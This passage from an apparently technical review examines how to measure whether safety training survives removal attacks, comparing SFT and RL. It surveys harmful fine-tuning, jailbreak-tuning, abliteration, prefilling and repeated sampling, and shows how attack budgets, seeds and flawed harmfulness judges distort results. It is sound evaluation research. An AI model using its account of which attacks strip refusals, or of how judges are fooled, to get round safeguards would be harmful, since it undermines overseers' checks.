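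Nie's small experiment is also evidence against distance as a full explanation. Heavy SFT and the RL run moved the model almost equally far (0.01093 and 0.01098), but RL kept 99% of the other abilities and heavy SFT kept 83%. Nie measured distance by comparing the words in the models' responses, not by KL divergence, so the result doesn't directly contradict *RL's Razor*.

Theory supports RL's advantage only under certain conditions. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of an old and a new behaviour. SFT on new data alone drives the share of the old behaviour to zero, while RL with a KL penalty can preserve it if RL's target includes the old behaviour. In simulations in *Retaining by Doing*, RL lost slightly more of the old behaviour than SFT when the model could represent only one behaviour at a time. RL also began to forget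 when the new behaviour was very far from anything the model already did.

These studies measure how much of a model's earlier training a method erases, but durability depends on how well the method's own results survive later training. If a developer trains a model to refuse and a customer then trains it on maths, *RL's Razor* suggests that the customer will do less damage with RL than with SFT. It doesn't predict whether refusals trained with RL will survive the customer's training better than those trained with SFT.

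Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, directly measured how far later fine-tuning moved models from their safety-trained versions. They trained Mistral and four sizes of Qwen2.5 to be safe with GRPO, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K with a wide range of settings. The further a model moved, the lower its safety reward fell, although larger models lost less. Because all the models had the same kind of safety training, the result shows that the strength of the later training matters, but not whether RL made the refusals more or less durable.

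### When distance is part of the method's effect

Distance from the starting model can be both a mediator and a confounder. Some of it comes from the method, as when RL stays closer because it learns from the model's own responses. The rest comes from choices the developer could have made differently, such as β, the learning rate and the number of passes.

It is unclear whether this mediator, distance from the starting model, would make safety easier or harder to remove. *RL's Razor* shows that staying close helps preserve older abilities. But in the toy example, the version that moved further kept more of its refusals, and Perin and colleagues often found the same when they moved models further in the safety direction. If RL's refusals are closer to the starting model's behaviour, that closeness might make them easier to remove.

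In an invented example, SFT moves a model 10 units from its starting point and RL moves it 4, and each unit of distance lowers harmfulness after an attack by 0.03. At the same distance, RL leaves the model 0.10 less harmful than SFT does. But RL moves the model 6 units less, which adds 0.18, so the RL model ends up 0.08 more harmful overall. Comparing models at equal distance therefore favors RL, while comparing the methods as developers normally use them favors SFT. Both comparisons are valid, and a paper should make clear which one it reports.

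Matching the distances can also lead to strange comparisons. In the instruction-following test, SFT moved Llama about 23 times as far as GRPO did. To match them, a researcher would have to stop SFT very early or push GRPO far beyond its usual range. Either change might produce a model that refuses less well than a normally trained one. Researchers can avoid choosing a single match by training models with each method at several strengths.

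### OpenAI's compute-matched experiment

Jagadeesh and colleagues took more care than most to keep the amount of training equal. They used a language model to write realistic conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 areas including health, law and business. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. They then trained one model with RL on a mix of 5% these conversations and 95% OpenAI's standard RL data. The baseline started from the same point and used the same amount of compute, but was trained only on the standard data.

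The model with the additional conversations scored better on 44 of 53 independent tests of safety, alignment and health, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. A version in which the 5% contained only health conversations still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health.

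Matching compute doesn't show whether the conversations or the reward caused the improvement, so the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction following. This model did not improve significantly over the baseline on any of ten representative tests, while the model with the original reward improved significantly on seven. The control is unusually informative because it keeps the prompts and the type of training the same, so the difference must come from what the reward favoured.

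More frequent refusals explain only part of the improvement. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. On prompts that neither model refused, the new model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests.

They then tried to steer both models with instructions placed before the conversation. The table gives average scores on five tests of health and mental health advice, where higher is better.

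| Instruction | Compute-matched baseline | Model with trait training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Give bad medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Give disallowed mental health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Give careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The bad medical instruction lowered the baseline's score by 0.251 and the new model's by 0.119. The mental health instruction lowered them by 0.211 and 0.032. Both models responded about equally well to the helpful instruction, so the training didn't just make the new model ignore instructions. The new model also started higher, so it did better on both the final score and the size of the drop. This is good evidence that, at equal compute, the choice of reward can make behaviour harder to change with a prompt.

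The test that fine-tuned models on bad medical advice is the closest to safety removal, but it had a weaker control because its baseline was a model from before RL rather than the compute-matched one. The next table shows how far each score fell.

| Test | Pre-RL baseline | Model with trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
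| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour guidelines | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model learned to give bad health advice almost as thoroughly as the baseline, but the damage spread much less to other areas. However, the trait-trained model had also received RL that the baseline hadn't, and 95% of that RL was on standard data. As Jagadeesh and colleagues concede, the comparison doesn't isolate their method, and the amount of training could account for the whole difference between 0.36 and 0.08.

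Repeating the fine-tuning on the compute-matched baseline would show how much of the protection came from the new reward. It still wouldn't control for distance from the starting model, since two runs with equal compute can move a model by different amounts and the paper doesn't report how far either run moved it. It also couldn't show whether RL produces more durable safety than SFT, because no model in the study learned the same traits by SFT.

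## Choice of removal attack and its budget

OpenAI's trait-trained model resisted a harmful instruction much better than its baseline did, but harmful fine-tuning lowered its HealthBench score by nearly as much as it lowered that test's baseline. The two tests used different baselines as well as different attacks, but resistance to one kind of attack need not carry over to another. A comparison of training methods can therefore depend on which attack the researcher picks and how strongly they apply it.

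### What the attacks change

Most published removal attacks fine-tune the weights. The training data may be harmful requests with compliant answers, or harmless material that weakens the model's refusals as a side effect. The attacker can update every weight or train only a LoRA adapter. Jailbreak-tuning adds a jailbreak prompt to the harmful training examples.

Other attacks change the model's internal activations, either by removing the refusal direction or by adding a perturbation that makes compliance more likely. Abliteration edits the weights to remove that direction permanently, without any training.

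An attacker can also change only the model's input. Some attacks search automatically for a prompt that gets a harmful answer, and others fill the prompt with worked examples. Prefilling supplies the opening words of the response. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that testing only harmful fine-tuning is incomplete, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate prompts or internal states with far fewer resources.

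In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues report that the most damaging attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning that sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. It scored highest on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it updated every weight and 0.81 with LoRA, and the other harmful fine-tuning attacks averaged 0.76 to 0.79.

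The attack on the prompt's numerical representation, which leaves the weights unchanged, had fairly mild effects on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

### Rankings that depend on the attack

One of the defended models in TamperBench, CRL, is a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to keep its internal states on harmful topics distinct from those on harmless ones. After harmless fine-tuning, it averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. After malicious attacks, both averaged 0.85, and their worst scores were 0.87 and 0.88. A company whose customers fine-tune its model on their own data might therefore reasonably prefer CRL, while a regulator worried about deliberate misuse would see almost no difference between the two models.

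Even the figures for harmless fine-tuning are close to a worst case, because Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful of the 40 settings they tried. A customer who wasn't trying to remove the safeguards would probably do less damage to either model.

The choice of attack can also reverse a ranking. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two defences against fine-tuning by applying each to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and attacking the resulting model without any fine-tuning. TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training and teaches the model to keep refusing afterwards. SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on requests from BeaverTails.

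| Model | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |

SEAM looks slightly safer than TAR before any attack and after prefilling, but it is far less safe after abliteration. A ranking based on one of these attacks would therefore be a poor guide to the other. SEAM's developers designed it to resist fine-tuning, so its weakness under abliteration doesn't contradict their claims. The size of TAR's advantage is uncertain on HarmBench, a different set of requests, because the paper gives TAR's attack success rate under abliteration as 33% in one place and 77% in another.

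O'Brien and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared pretraining filters with circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal states on harmful topics. They measured how well each model answered questions about biological threats.

| Attack | Safeguard that held up better |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on threat-related biology text | Filtering |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | Filtering |
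| Automatically optimised prompt | Filtering, on average |
| Sixteen example questions and answers in the prompt | Circuit breaking |
| Passage containing the answer in the prompt | Circuit breaking |
| Disturbed internal states | Depends on the question format |

It is fairly clear why the ranking of filtering and circuit breaking depends on the attack. Filtering removes knowledge, which an attacker can put back through the prompt, while circuit breaking leaves much of the knowledge in the weights, where fine-tuning can bring it out again. If SFT and RL differed in a similar way, a researcher could make either one look more robust by choosing the attack. Nobody has an equally clear account of what SFT and RL leave behind, so it is hard to predict which attacks would favour which method.

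### The attacker's training objective

Attacks that all use harmful fine-tuning can still give different results. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models on 390 harmful requests using several training methods. SFT trained the models to imitate harmful answers. The preference methods, DPO and ORPO, reversed the usual pairs, so the models learned to prefer the harmful answer to the refusal. Every method except full SFT used LoRA, which trained less than 1% of the weights. The next table shows the share of test requests that received an unsafe answer.

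| Model | Before attack | SFT with LoRA | DPO | ORPO | Full SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Gemma 2 looks by far the most durable of the four when the attack is SFT with LoRA, but the least safe when it is ORPO. The attacker's objective also mattered more for Gemma 2 than the number of weights the attack could change, since ORPO did more damage than SFT on the whole network. The number of weights still had a large effect (0.09 versus 0.51).

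Zhang and colleagues attribute ORPO's success to its two-part objective. Like DPO, it makes the refusal less likely relative to the harmful answer, and like SFT, it trains the model to produce that answer word by word. When they examined how Gemma 2 processed one harmful request, they found that DPO had weakened the refusal to hesitation, while ORPO had replaced it with harmful content.

This explanation may be right for Gemma 2, but full SFT did more damage than ORPO on GLM-4 and slightly more on Mistral. The researchers also used default settings for every model, and the learning rate for SFT was nearly seven times that for the preference methods. The comparison between objectives is therefore partly a comparison between learning rates, and SFT might have removed Gemma 2's safety at a different rate.

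The amount of data also changed the ranking of the attacks. SFT with LoRA made Llama 3.1 and GLM-4 much less safe with only 13 examples, while ORPO needed more data before it overtook SFT on average. A researcher with a small attack dataset would therefore probably conclude that SFT was the stronger attack.

Most attackers in published tests use SFT, whatever method produced the refusals. An SFT attack might undo refusals learned by SFT more easily than those learned by RL, or the reverse, which could bias comparisons of alignment methods. Zhang and colleagues couldn't isolate this effect because they attacked finished models whose developers had combined several methods.

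### Longer attacks

Zloczower and colleagues varied the length of the attack and kept its data and objective fixed. They applied six defences to four chat models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes. They repeated this at three learning rates, which gave 72 runs. In every run, the model was more harmful after fine-tuning than before, and StrongREJECT scores rose by an average of 0.372.

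Harmfulness rose in every run, by between 0.022 and 0.520, so no defence prevented the rise entirely, but some limited it more than others. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, over roughly the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so many of the defences didn't delay the rise much either.

The main exception was VAA on Zephyr-7B. VAA perturbs the weights during safety training and concentrates on the examples the model handles worst. With this defence, Zephyr's harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. However, the defended Zephyr scored only 0.425 on a test of general ability before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended version, so some of its apparent safety may come from being less capable. VAA also did no better than the other defences on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, where all six defended models were about as harmful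 as the undefended one.

Training for longer doesn't always make the model more harmful. With VAA on Qwen3-8B at the highest learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255 over the attack. An attacker who noticed this would keep an earlier checkpoint, so the final score understates what the attack achieved.

### Floor and ceiling effects

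Two models can look equally durable because the attack was too weak to affect either of them, which is a floor effect, or so strong that both gave way completely, which is a ceiling effect. Suppose harmfulness after b harmful examples is

H(b) = 0.9 · b² / (b² + k²)

where k is the number of examples needed to get halfway to the maximum of 0.9. In this invented case, k is 50 for model A and 100 for model B, so B takes twice as many examples to break.

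| Harmful examples | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| 70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.898 | 0.891 | 0.007 |

If these were success rates on 100 test requests, the gap in the middle row would be more than four standard errors. The gaps in the other two rows would be less than one standard error, so the researcher would see no difference between the models there.

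TamperBench's main results for undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters look like a ceiling effect. The models' averages after malicious attacks all lie between 0.82 and 0.85, even though the models differ in base model, safety data and training method. Any effect of those differences on durability has almost disappeared by the end of the attack.

The ceiling can also differ between models. Under harmful fine-tuning with LoRA, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and the 8B version reached 0.83. The larger model probably gives better answers once it complies, so its higher score doesn't necessarily mean its refusals were easier to remove.

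Hossain and colleagues also ran a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, and the defences had more effect against it. Without a defence, Qwen3-8B and the base version of Llama-3-8B both had a harmfulness score of 0.56 after this attack. Once the researchers had tuned its settings, the defence Booster lowered the score to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B but only to 0.41 for the Llama model. A tuned version of TAR lowered the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full-strength attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82.

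Both results are correct, and how much each matters depends on the attacker. If an attacker can easily run the full-strength attack, a defence that works only against the weaker one gives little security. The weaker attack still shows that the defences changed something about the models, which can't be seen under the stronger one. A researcher asking whether SFT and RL differ at all would learn more from an attack of intermediate strength, chosen on a separate model so the choice can't favour either method.

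Measuring along the whole attack avoids having to guess the right strength. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, point out that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if they end at the same level. They multiply a model's safety score by its general ability at each measurement and combine the products over the whole attack:

TRI = ∫ safety(t) · capability(t) dt

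Here t is the training step, and a higher "tamper resistance integral" (TRI) is better. The two scores are multiplied, so a model can't get a high TRI by becoming safe but useless.

The formula affects the ranking too. A Llama model defended with TAR came last of 11 because its average ability was only 0.144, although its average safety was 0.917. In TamperBench, TAR's worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. TamperBench limited how much ability each model could lose during the attack, from its own starting point. TAR had already fallen to about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before the attack, against about 0.45 for the undefended model, and that loss didn't count against it in the harmfulness score. The two benchmarks also used different tests of safety, so the formula is only part of the explanation.

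A single number for the whole attack loses information. Dahlgren and Muhamed measured each model every 100 steps for 500 steps, so they couldn't distinguish a model that failed at step 10 from one that failed at step 90. They also used only 100 questions per benchmark, so the gap between an undefended Llama 3.1 model (0.316) and a defended Llama 3 model (0.321) is too small to mean much.

### How far budgets differ between studies

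O'Brien and colleagues surveyed the fine-tuning attacks in 10 earlier papers that tried to bring out dangerous biological knowledge. The largest attacks in those papers used 2 to 54,258 different examples, 1 to 128 examples per step, and 8 to 3,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues' own attacks used up to 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps. The survey covers only attacks targeting this kind of knowledge in models with at least a billion parameters, so the range across all removal attacks may be wider.

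The studies' attacks can't always be ranked by strength either. According to the survey, Łucki and colleagues (2024) trained for up to 3,000 steps with one example per step, while Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, trained for up to 500 steps with up to 128 examples per step. The first attack has six times as many steps, but if the second attack's largest step count and batch size belong to the same run, it processes about 64,000 examples, compared with 3,000 for the first. A claim that a model "resisted 500 steps" is hard to interpret without the batch size, the learning rate and the data.

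Such differences make it risky to combine results from separate papers. If one paper reports that SFT safety disappeared after 3,000 steps and another reports that RL safety survived 16 steps, the difference in attacks could explain the whole contrast. O'Brien and colleagues recorded the largest attack in each paper, which may be much longer than was needed to break the model, so a long recorded attack isn't evidence that a safeguard lasted.

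### Random variation and small changes to the attack

Repeating exactly the same attack can also give a different result. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) re-examined two defences, TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise pushes the model's internal states on harmful requests towards random noise, and its developers had reported that a defended model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

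The new tests of RepNoise used the same model, code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the training examples, which the researchers shuffled with five random seeds. At two of the three main learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs did about as much damage as the same attack on an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without shuffling, the researchers reproduced the original result, so the developers had reported it accurately, but it was only one of a wide range of outcomes.

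TAR had the same problem when Qi and colleagues reran three of its developers' attacks five times each. The developers had tested TAR against 28 attacks and reported resistance for up to 5,000 steps, but most of those attacks were fine-tuning with different settings. Other small changes also weakened the case for one or both defences, including a different software implementation of the same training, slightly different fine-tuning settings, and a different prompt template in the test.

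These experiments concern specialised defences, and ordinary SFT or RL models might vary less from run to run. But the experiments still show why one attack on each model isn't enough. Zloczower and colleagues used a single seed for each of their 72 runs, so the tiny differences between the defences on Llama-3.1 don't support any ranking.

How researchers summarise repeated runs matters too. The average describes a typical attack, while the worst run describes what an attacker can get by trying repeatedly. The worst run tends to get worse as the number of runs grows. If scores roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the worst of 5 runs will be about 0.06 above the average, and the worst of 40 about 0.11 above it. If the SFT model is attacked 40 times and the RL model 5 times, their worst runs will therefore differ by about 0.05 even if the models are equally durable.

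Even with equal numbers of runs, two methods with the same average can differ in their worst result. Suppose both average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for one and 0.10 for the other. The worst of five runs will be about 0.52 for the first and 0.62 for the second. This difference matters to a determined attacker, but it comes from how much each method's results vary between runs, which an average doesn't show.

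### Identical settings and tuned attacks

Using the same settings on every model can make the attack much stronger against one model than another, as Kuo and colleagues' abliteration experiment shows. They tried 96 settings, which varied the layer whose refusal direction they removed and the strength of the removal. Their main results count a request as a success if any setting produced a harmful answer. They also measured what smaller searches would achieve, again on BeaverTails.

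| Settings tried | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| 1, picked at random | 4% | 5% |
| 20, picked at random | 39% | 19% |
| 1, picked using separate requests | 58% | 6% |
| All 96 | 73% | 26% |

The two defences look the same under one random setting, but under one well-chosen setting SEAM's ASR is almost ten times TAR's. An experimenter who fixed one setting in advance for both models could easily have missed this difference, since most settings do little to either.

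The same difficulty affects fine-tuning. Dahlgren and Muhamed used one learning rate for all their main comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues used default settings for each attack. A model may do well in these tests because its safety is durable, or because the learning rate happens to work poorly on that model. Zloczower and colleagues reduced this risk by testing three rates and reporting the results for each separately.

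Hossain and colleagues tuned their fine-tuning attacks to each model and kept the most harmful result that preserved the model's abilities. This comes closer to each model's real worst case, although 40 trials may get closer for one model than for another. It is also more likely to produce a ceiling effect, because a search for the most harmful outcome will tend to find settings that remove every model's safety.

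Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety, which concerns whether an ordinary user will remove the safeguards by accident, from worst-case security, which concerns whether any attacker can remove them on purpose. The two need different tests. They compare worst-case security to the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Claims about durable safety should be as specific about the attacker's skill, tools and time.

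| Protocol | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Harmless fine-tuning at common settings, averaged over seeds | How much safety does an ordinary user remove by accident? |
| One harmful attack with identical settings | How do the models respond to this particular attack? |
| The same search effort on each model, keeping the worst result | How harmful can an attacker with this budget make each model? |
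| Repeated measurements during a tuned attack | How much training does each level of harmfulness cost the attacker? |

Identical settings are less of a problem when the models are SFT and RL versions of the same base model, since they share an architecture and pretraining. But the best learning rate for the attack could still differ between the two versions. A small search on each would show whether it does, and would take little compute compared with training the models.

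Like the attacks, the alignment methods need tuning. In TamperBench, tuning a defence's settings reduced the damage to general ability in five of six cases and also improved resistance to the weaker attack. A carefully tuned RL model might therefore keep its safety longer under attack than an SFT model trained at default settings because its developers put more work into it, even if the attack was fair to both.

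## Choice of harmfulness judge and scoring rule

After an attack, a judge decides which of the model's answers are harmful, and every judge makes some mistakes. If those mistakes differ between an SFT model and an RL model, the comparison can show a difference in durability that doesn't exist or hide a real one.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand behind an attack success rate (ASR) as a probability. The definition requires a success criterion (what a perfect judge would count as harmful), a distribution of harmful requests, the conditions of the attack (such as the attacker's knowledge and resources), and a rule for combining several attempts at the same request.

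Two attack success rates (ASRs) can show which model is safer only if the probabilities behind them are comparable and each ASR measures its own probability well. The probabilities aren't comparable if one model gets a single attempt per request and the other gets fifty. The measurement is poor if the judge's verdicts don't match the success criterion, or if the test requests don't represent the ones the claim is about. Adding test requests doesn't fix these problems, because it reduces only random error.

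The framework covers attacks that work through prompts and leave the weights unchanged. An attack on the weights creates a new model, and repeating it with another random seed creates a slightly different one. One reasonable estimand is therefore

α = average over seeds of P(the attacked model gives a harmful response to a random request)

A researcher worried about determined attackers might prefer to use the highest value across a stated number of seeds. Either way, the definition has to specify the attack's data, objective and budget, how the attacker chooses settings, how much ability the model may lose, and the prompt template for the test.

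The rule for choosing attack settings can also bias the harm scores. For each attack, Hossain and colleagues kept the setting with the highest StrongREJECT score, and this kind of selection tends to favour settings where the judge overestimates harm. Scoring the chosen setting again on new requests would remove some of this bias, but not the part caused by the judge's consistent mistakes.

### How judge errors change the score

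Let α be the true share of responses that are harmful. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it marks as harmful, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it marks as harmful. Harmful responses contribute TPR · α to the score. Harmless ones make up the remaining 1 − α and contribute FPR · (1 − α). With one response per request,

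expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true attack success rate (ASR) of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected ASRs based on the judge's labels are 0.60 and 0.46. These figures determine the judge's false positive and false negative rates for each model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful responses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
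| TPR | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Judge accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.60 | 0.46 |

If half of each model's responses are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of model A's harmful responses and 30% of its harmless ones, the measured harm rate for model A is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. If the judge flags 76% and 16% for model B, the measured rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. The judge's mistakes on model A are mostly false alarms, while on model B it more often misses real harm. Its overall accuracy is 80% on both models, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong and would report that model A was 14 points less safe.

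A judge with the same error rates on both models can shrink a true difference between them but not reverse it, as long as its true positive rate is higher than its false positive rate. If the error rates differ between models, the judge can also reverse the difference.

Reporting the rise instead of the final level sometimes helps. If a judge's error rates stay constant during an attack, the measured rise is the true rise multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is 0.60 for both models in the table. If both had started from a true rate of 0.10, both would show a rise of 0.24 instead of the true 0.40, and the false gap would disappear. But attacks on the weights change how a model writes, which could easily change the judge's error rates too.

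### Correcting for the errors

Solving the formula for α gives a correction:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The corrected rate is (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for model A and (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for model B, which matches the true rate in both cases. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for language-model judges. Researchers estimate the error rates by having people label a sample of responses.

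Labelling is expensive, but estimating the error rates on one model and reusing them for the other can make the comparison worse. With model A's rates, model B's corrected score would be (0.46 − 0.30)/0.60, or about 0.27, and the false gap would grow from 0.14 to 0.23.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found this problem in real data, although the judges marked exam answers as correct or incorrect. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But when Mistral Large judged the answers, Gemma's raw score was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's, and a correction that used the same judge error rates for both models widened the gap to 33.0 points. The judge did little better than guessing on Gemma's answers, where TPR − FPR was 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

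A different method, which starts from separate human labels for each model, got the direction right but estimated Gemma's lead at 14 to 15 points. No correction makes the comparison reliable when the judge is this poor.

Close comparisons are risky even with better judges. On maths questions, Gemma led by only 0.3 points, but it trailed by 4.6 points in the raw scores. Errors of this size could well hide a true difference in durability between SFT and RL.

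### How training methods could affect the judge

Differences in refusal style are one possible cause. Any judge will recognise the refusals of an SFT model trained on stock apologies, but a model that has learned more varied refusals may decline without a familiar phrase, and a judge that searches for such phrases will count the response as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which both a rule-based judge and GPT-4 often mistook a safe behaviour specific to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

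Apologies can also mislead a judge in the other direction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, cites an experiment in which adding an apologetic opening shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. If fine-tuning removes the refusal but leaves the apology that came before it, the judge might still score the response as safe.

The length of a response might also affect its score. HarmBench found that attack success rates fell as models generated more tokens. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that this reflects judge error, since adding text to the end of a harmful answer seldom makes it harmless. If one training method produces longer answers than another, it may look safer for this reason alone.

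Partial answers are hard to classify, even for people. In an audit reported in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 responses as safe, harmful, or ambiguous, and after settling their disagreements they still classed 108 as ambiguous or partial. On the other 132, GPT-4o's labels matched theirs 103 times and those of Llama Guard, a model built to detect unsafe content, 102 times. The sample deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges disagreed, so a judge would do better on typical output. But a model that has learned to give the safe part of an answer and withhold the rest will produce more borderline responses than one that refuses outright.

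Judges can also differ in how strict they are. *MUSE* (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 as judges on 190 conversation turns. The two agreed on 83.7% of them, but GPT-4o recorded full compliance in 12.1% and GPT-5.2 in only 4.7%. In all 14 disagreements about full compliance, GPT-4o recorded it and GPT-5.2 did not.

The choice of judge can even reverse a ranking. In another study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, an attack had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

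In a milder example from TamperBench, the defended model CRL and its undefended counterpart tied after malicious attacks under the benchmark's main evaluator. The small fine-tuned evaluator scored CRL at 0.70 and the undefended model at 0.76, even though it was trained on scores produced with the StrongREJECT rubric. Whether CRL appears to protect against malicious attacks at all therefore depends on the evaluator.

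Online RL could also bias the comparison if the reward comes from a model similar to the judge. Training would then favour responses that this kind of judge rates as safe, including some that are not. An SFT model wouldn't have been trained this way, but it could have a related advantage if the judge also generated its training examples, since some judges score their own text higher.

There is little direct evidence on how often these effects occur between SFT and RL versions of the same model. A researcher can check by having people label responses from each version, before and after the attack, and reporting the judge's true and false positive rates separately for each.

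### The Coin Flip audit

The largest of these audits used 100 requests from HarmBench and four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B, and the 1B and 27B versions of Gemma 3. The researchers sent the requests directly and also used four automated attacks on the prompt. They kept the responses that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge scored above 0.5, and people labelled 6,642 of them on a scale from outright refusal to full compliance.

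People considered 1,437 of the responses harmful and 5,205 harmless. So about 78% of the labelled responses were false alarms by StrongREJECT. (The paper appears to print the two percentages the wrong way round, but its counts are clear.)

The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. On responses to direct requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama and 58% for the larger Gemma. Moving the threshold between "safe" and "harmful" wouldn't have helped much, because the judges' scores barely separated the two groups. Combining judges didn't solve the problem either, since they were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong.

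*A Coin Flip for Safety* concludes that judges are only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial tests. That is too broad, because people labelled only responses that one judge had already flagged. Suppose an attack produces 850 clear refusals and 150 flagged responses. A second judge that recognises every clear refusal but is right about only 55% of the flagged responses would be 93% accurate overall. The audit is good evidence that judges are unreliable on flagged responses, which matter a great deal for an attack success rate, but it doesn't measure their accuracy on all output.

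It also included no attacks on the weights. After harmful fine-tuning, a model often complies openly, which is probably easier to judge than the distorted text that some prompt attacks produce. The 78% false-alarm rate is therefore a poor guide to the errors in TamperBench's scores, even though both studies used StrongREJECT.

The researchers corrected reported ASRs by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. In one comparison, this moved the Best-of-N attack from the highest ASR to the lowest. Best-of-N tries each request up to 10,000 times with small random changes to the text, which gives the judge many chances to wrongly flag a response as harmful.

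The precision correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful responses that the judge missed. With one response per request, the corrected score equals TPR · α. For the two models in the earlier table, the corrected scores would be 0.45 and 0.38, although the true rate is 0.50 for both. The correction therefore only halves the false gap between them. The audit can't provide the TPR because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had passed as safe.

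### One attempt or many

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because of a published comparison between two attacks on Llama 2 13B. One attack, Generation Exploitation, had an ASR of 0.89. It sampled eight responses per request under each of 49 decoding settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392. The other, GCG, had an ASR of 0.31 but produced only one response per request. The two ASRs measure different things, so they can't show which attack is better.

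In tests on Llama 2, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the attack success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 under most decoding settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings made responses more random. Repeating a plain harmful request 50 times at a very random setting succeeded for 83% of requests on the 7B model. In another study, the best of 17 more elaborate attacks reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

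The number of attempts per request can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose an attacked SFT model always complies with 20% of requests and never with the rest, while an attacked RL model has a 5% chance of complying with any request on each attempt. With one attempt per request, the SFT model's ASR is 20% and the RL model's is 5%. With 50 attempts, the SFT model's ASR stays at 20%, but the RL model's rises to 92%. Real models won't differ this starkly, but one alignment method could well leave a model's responses more varied than another method would.

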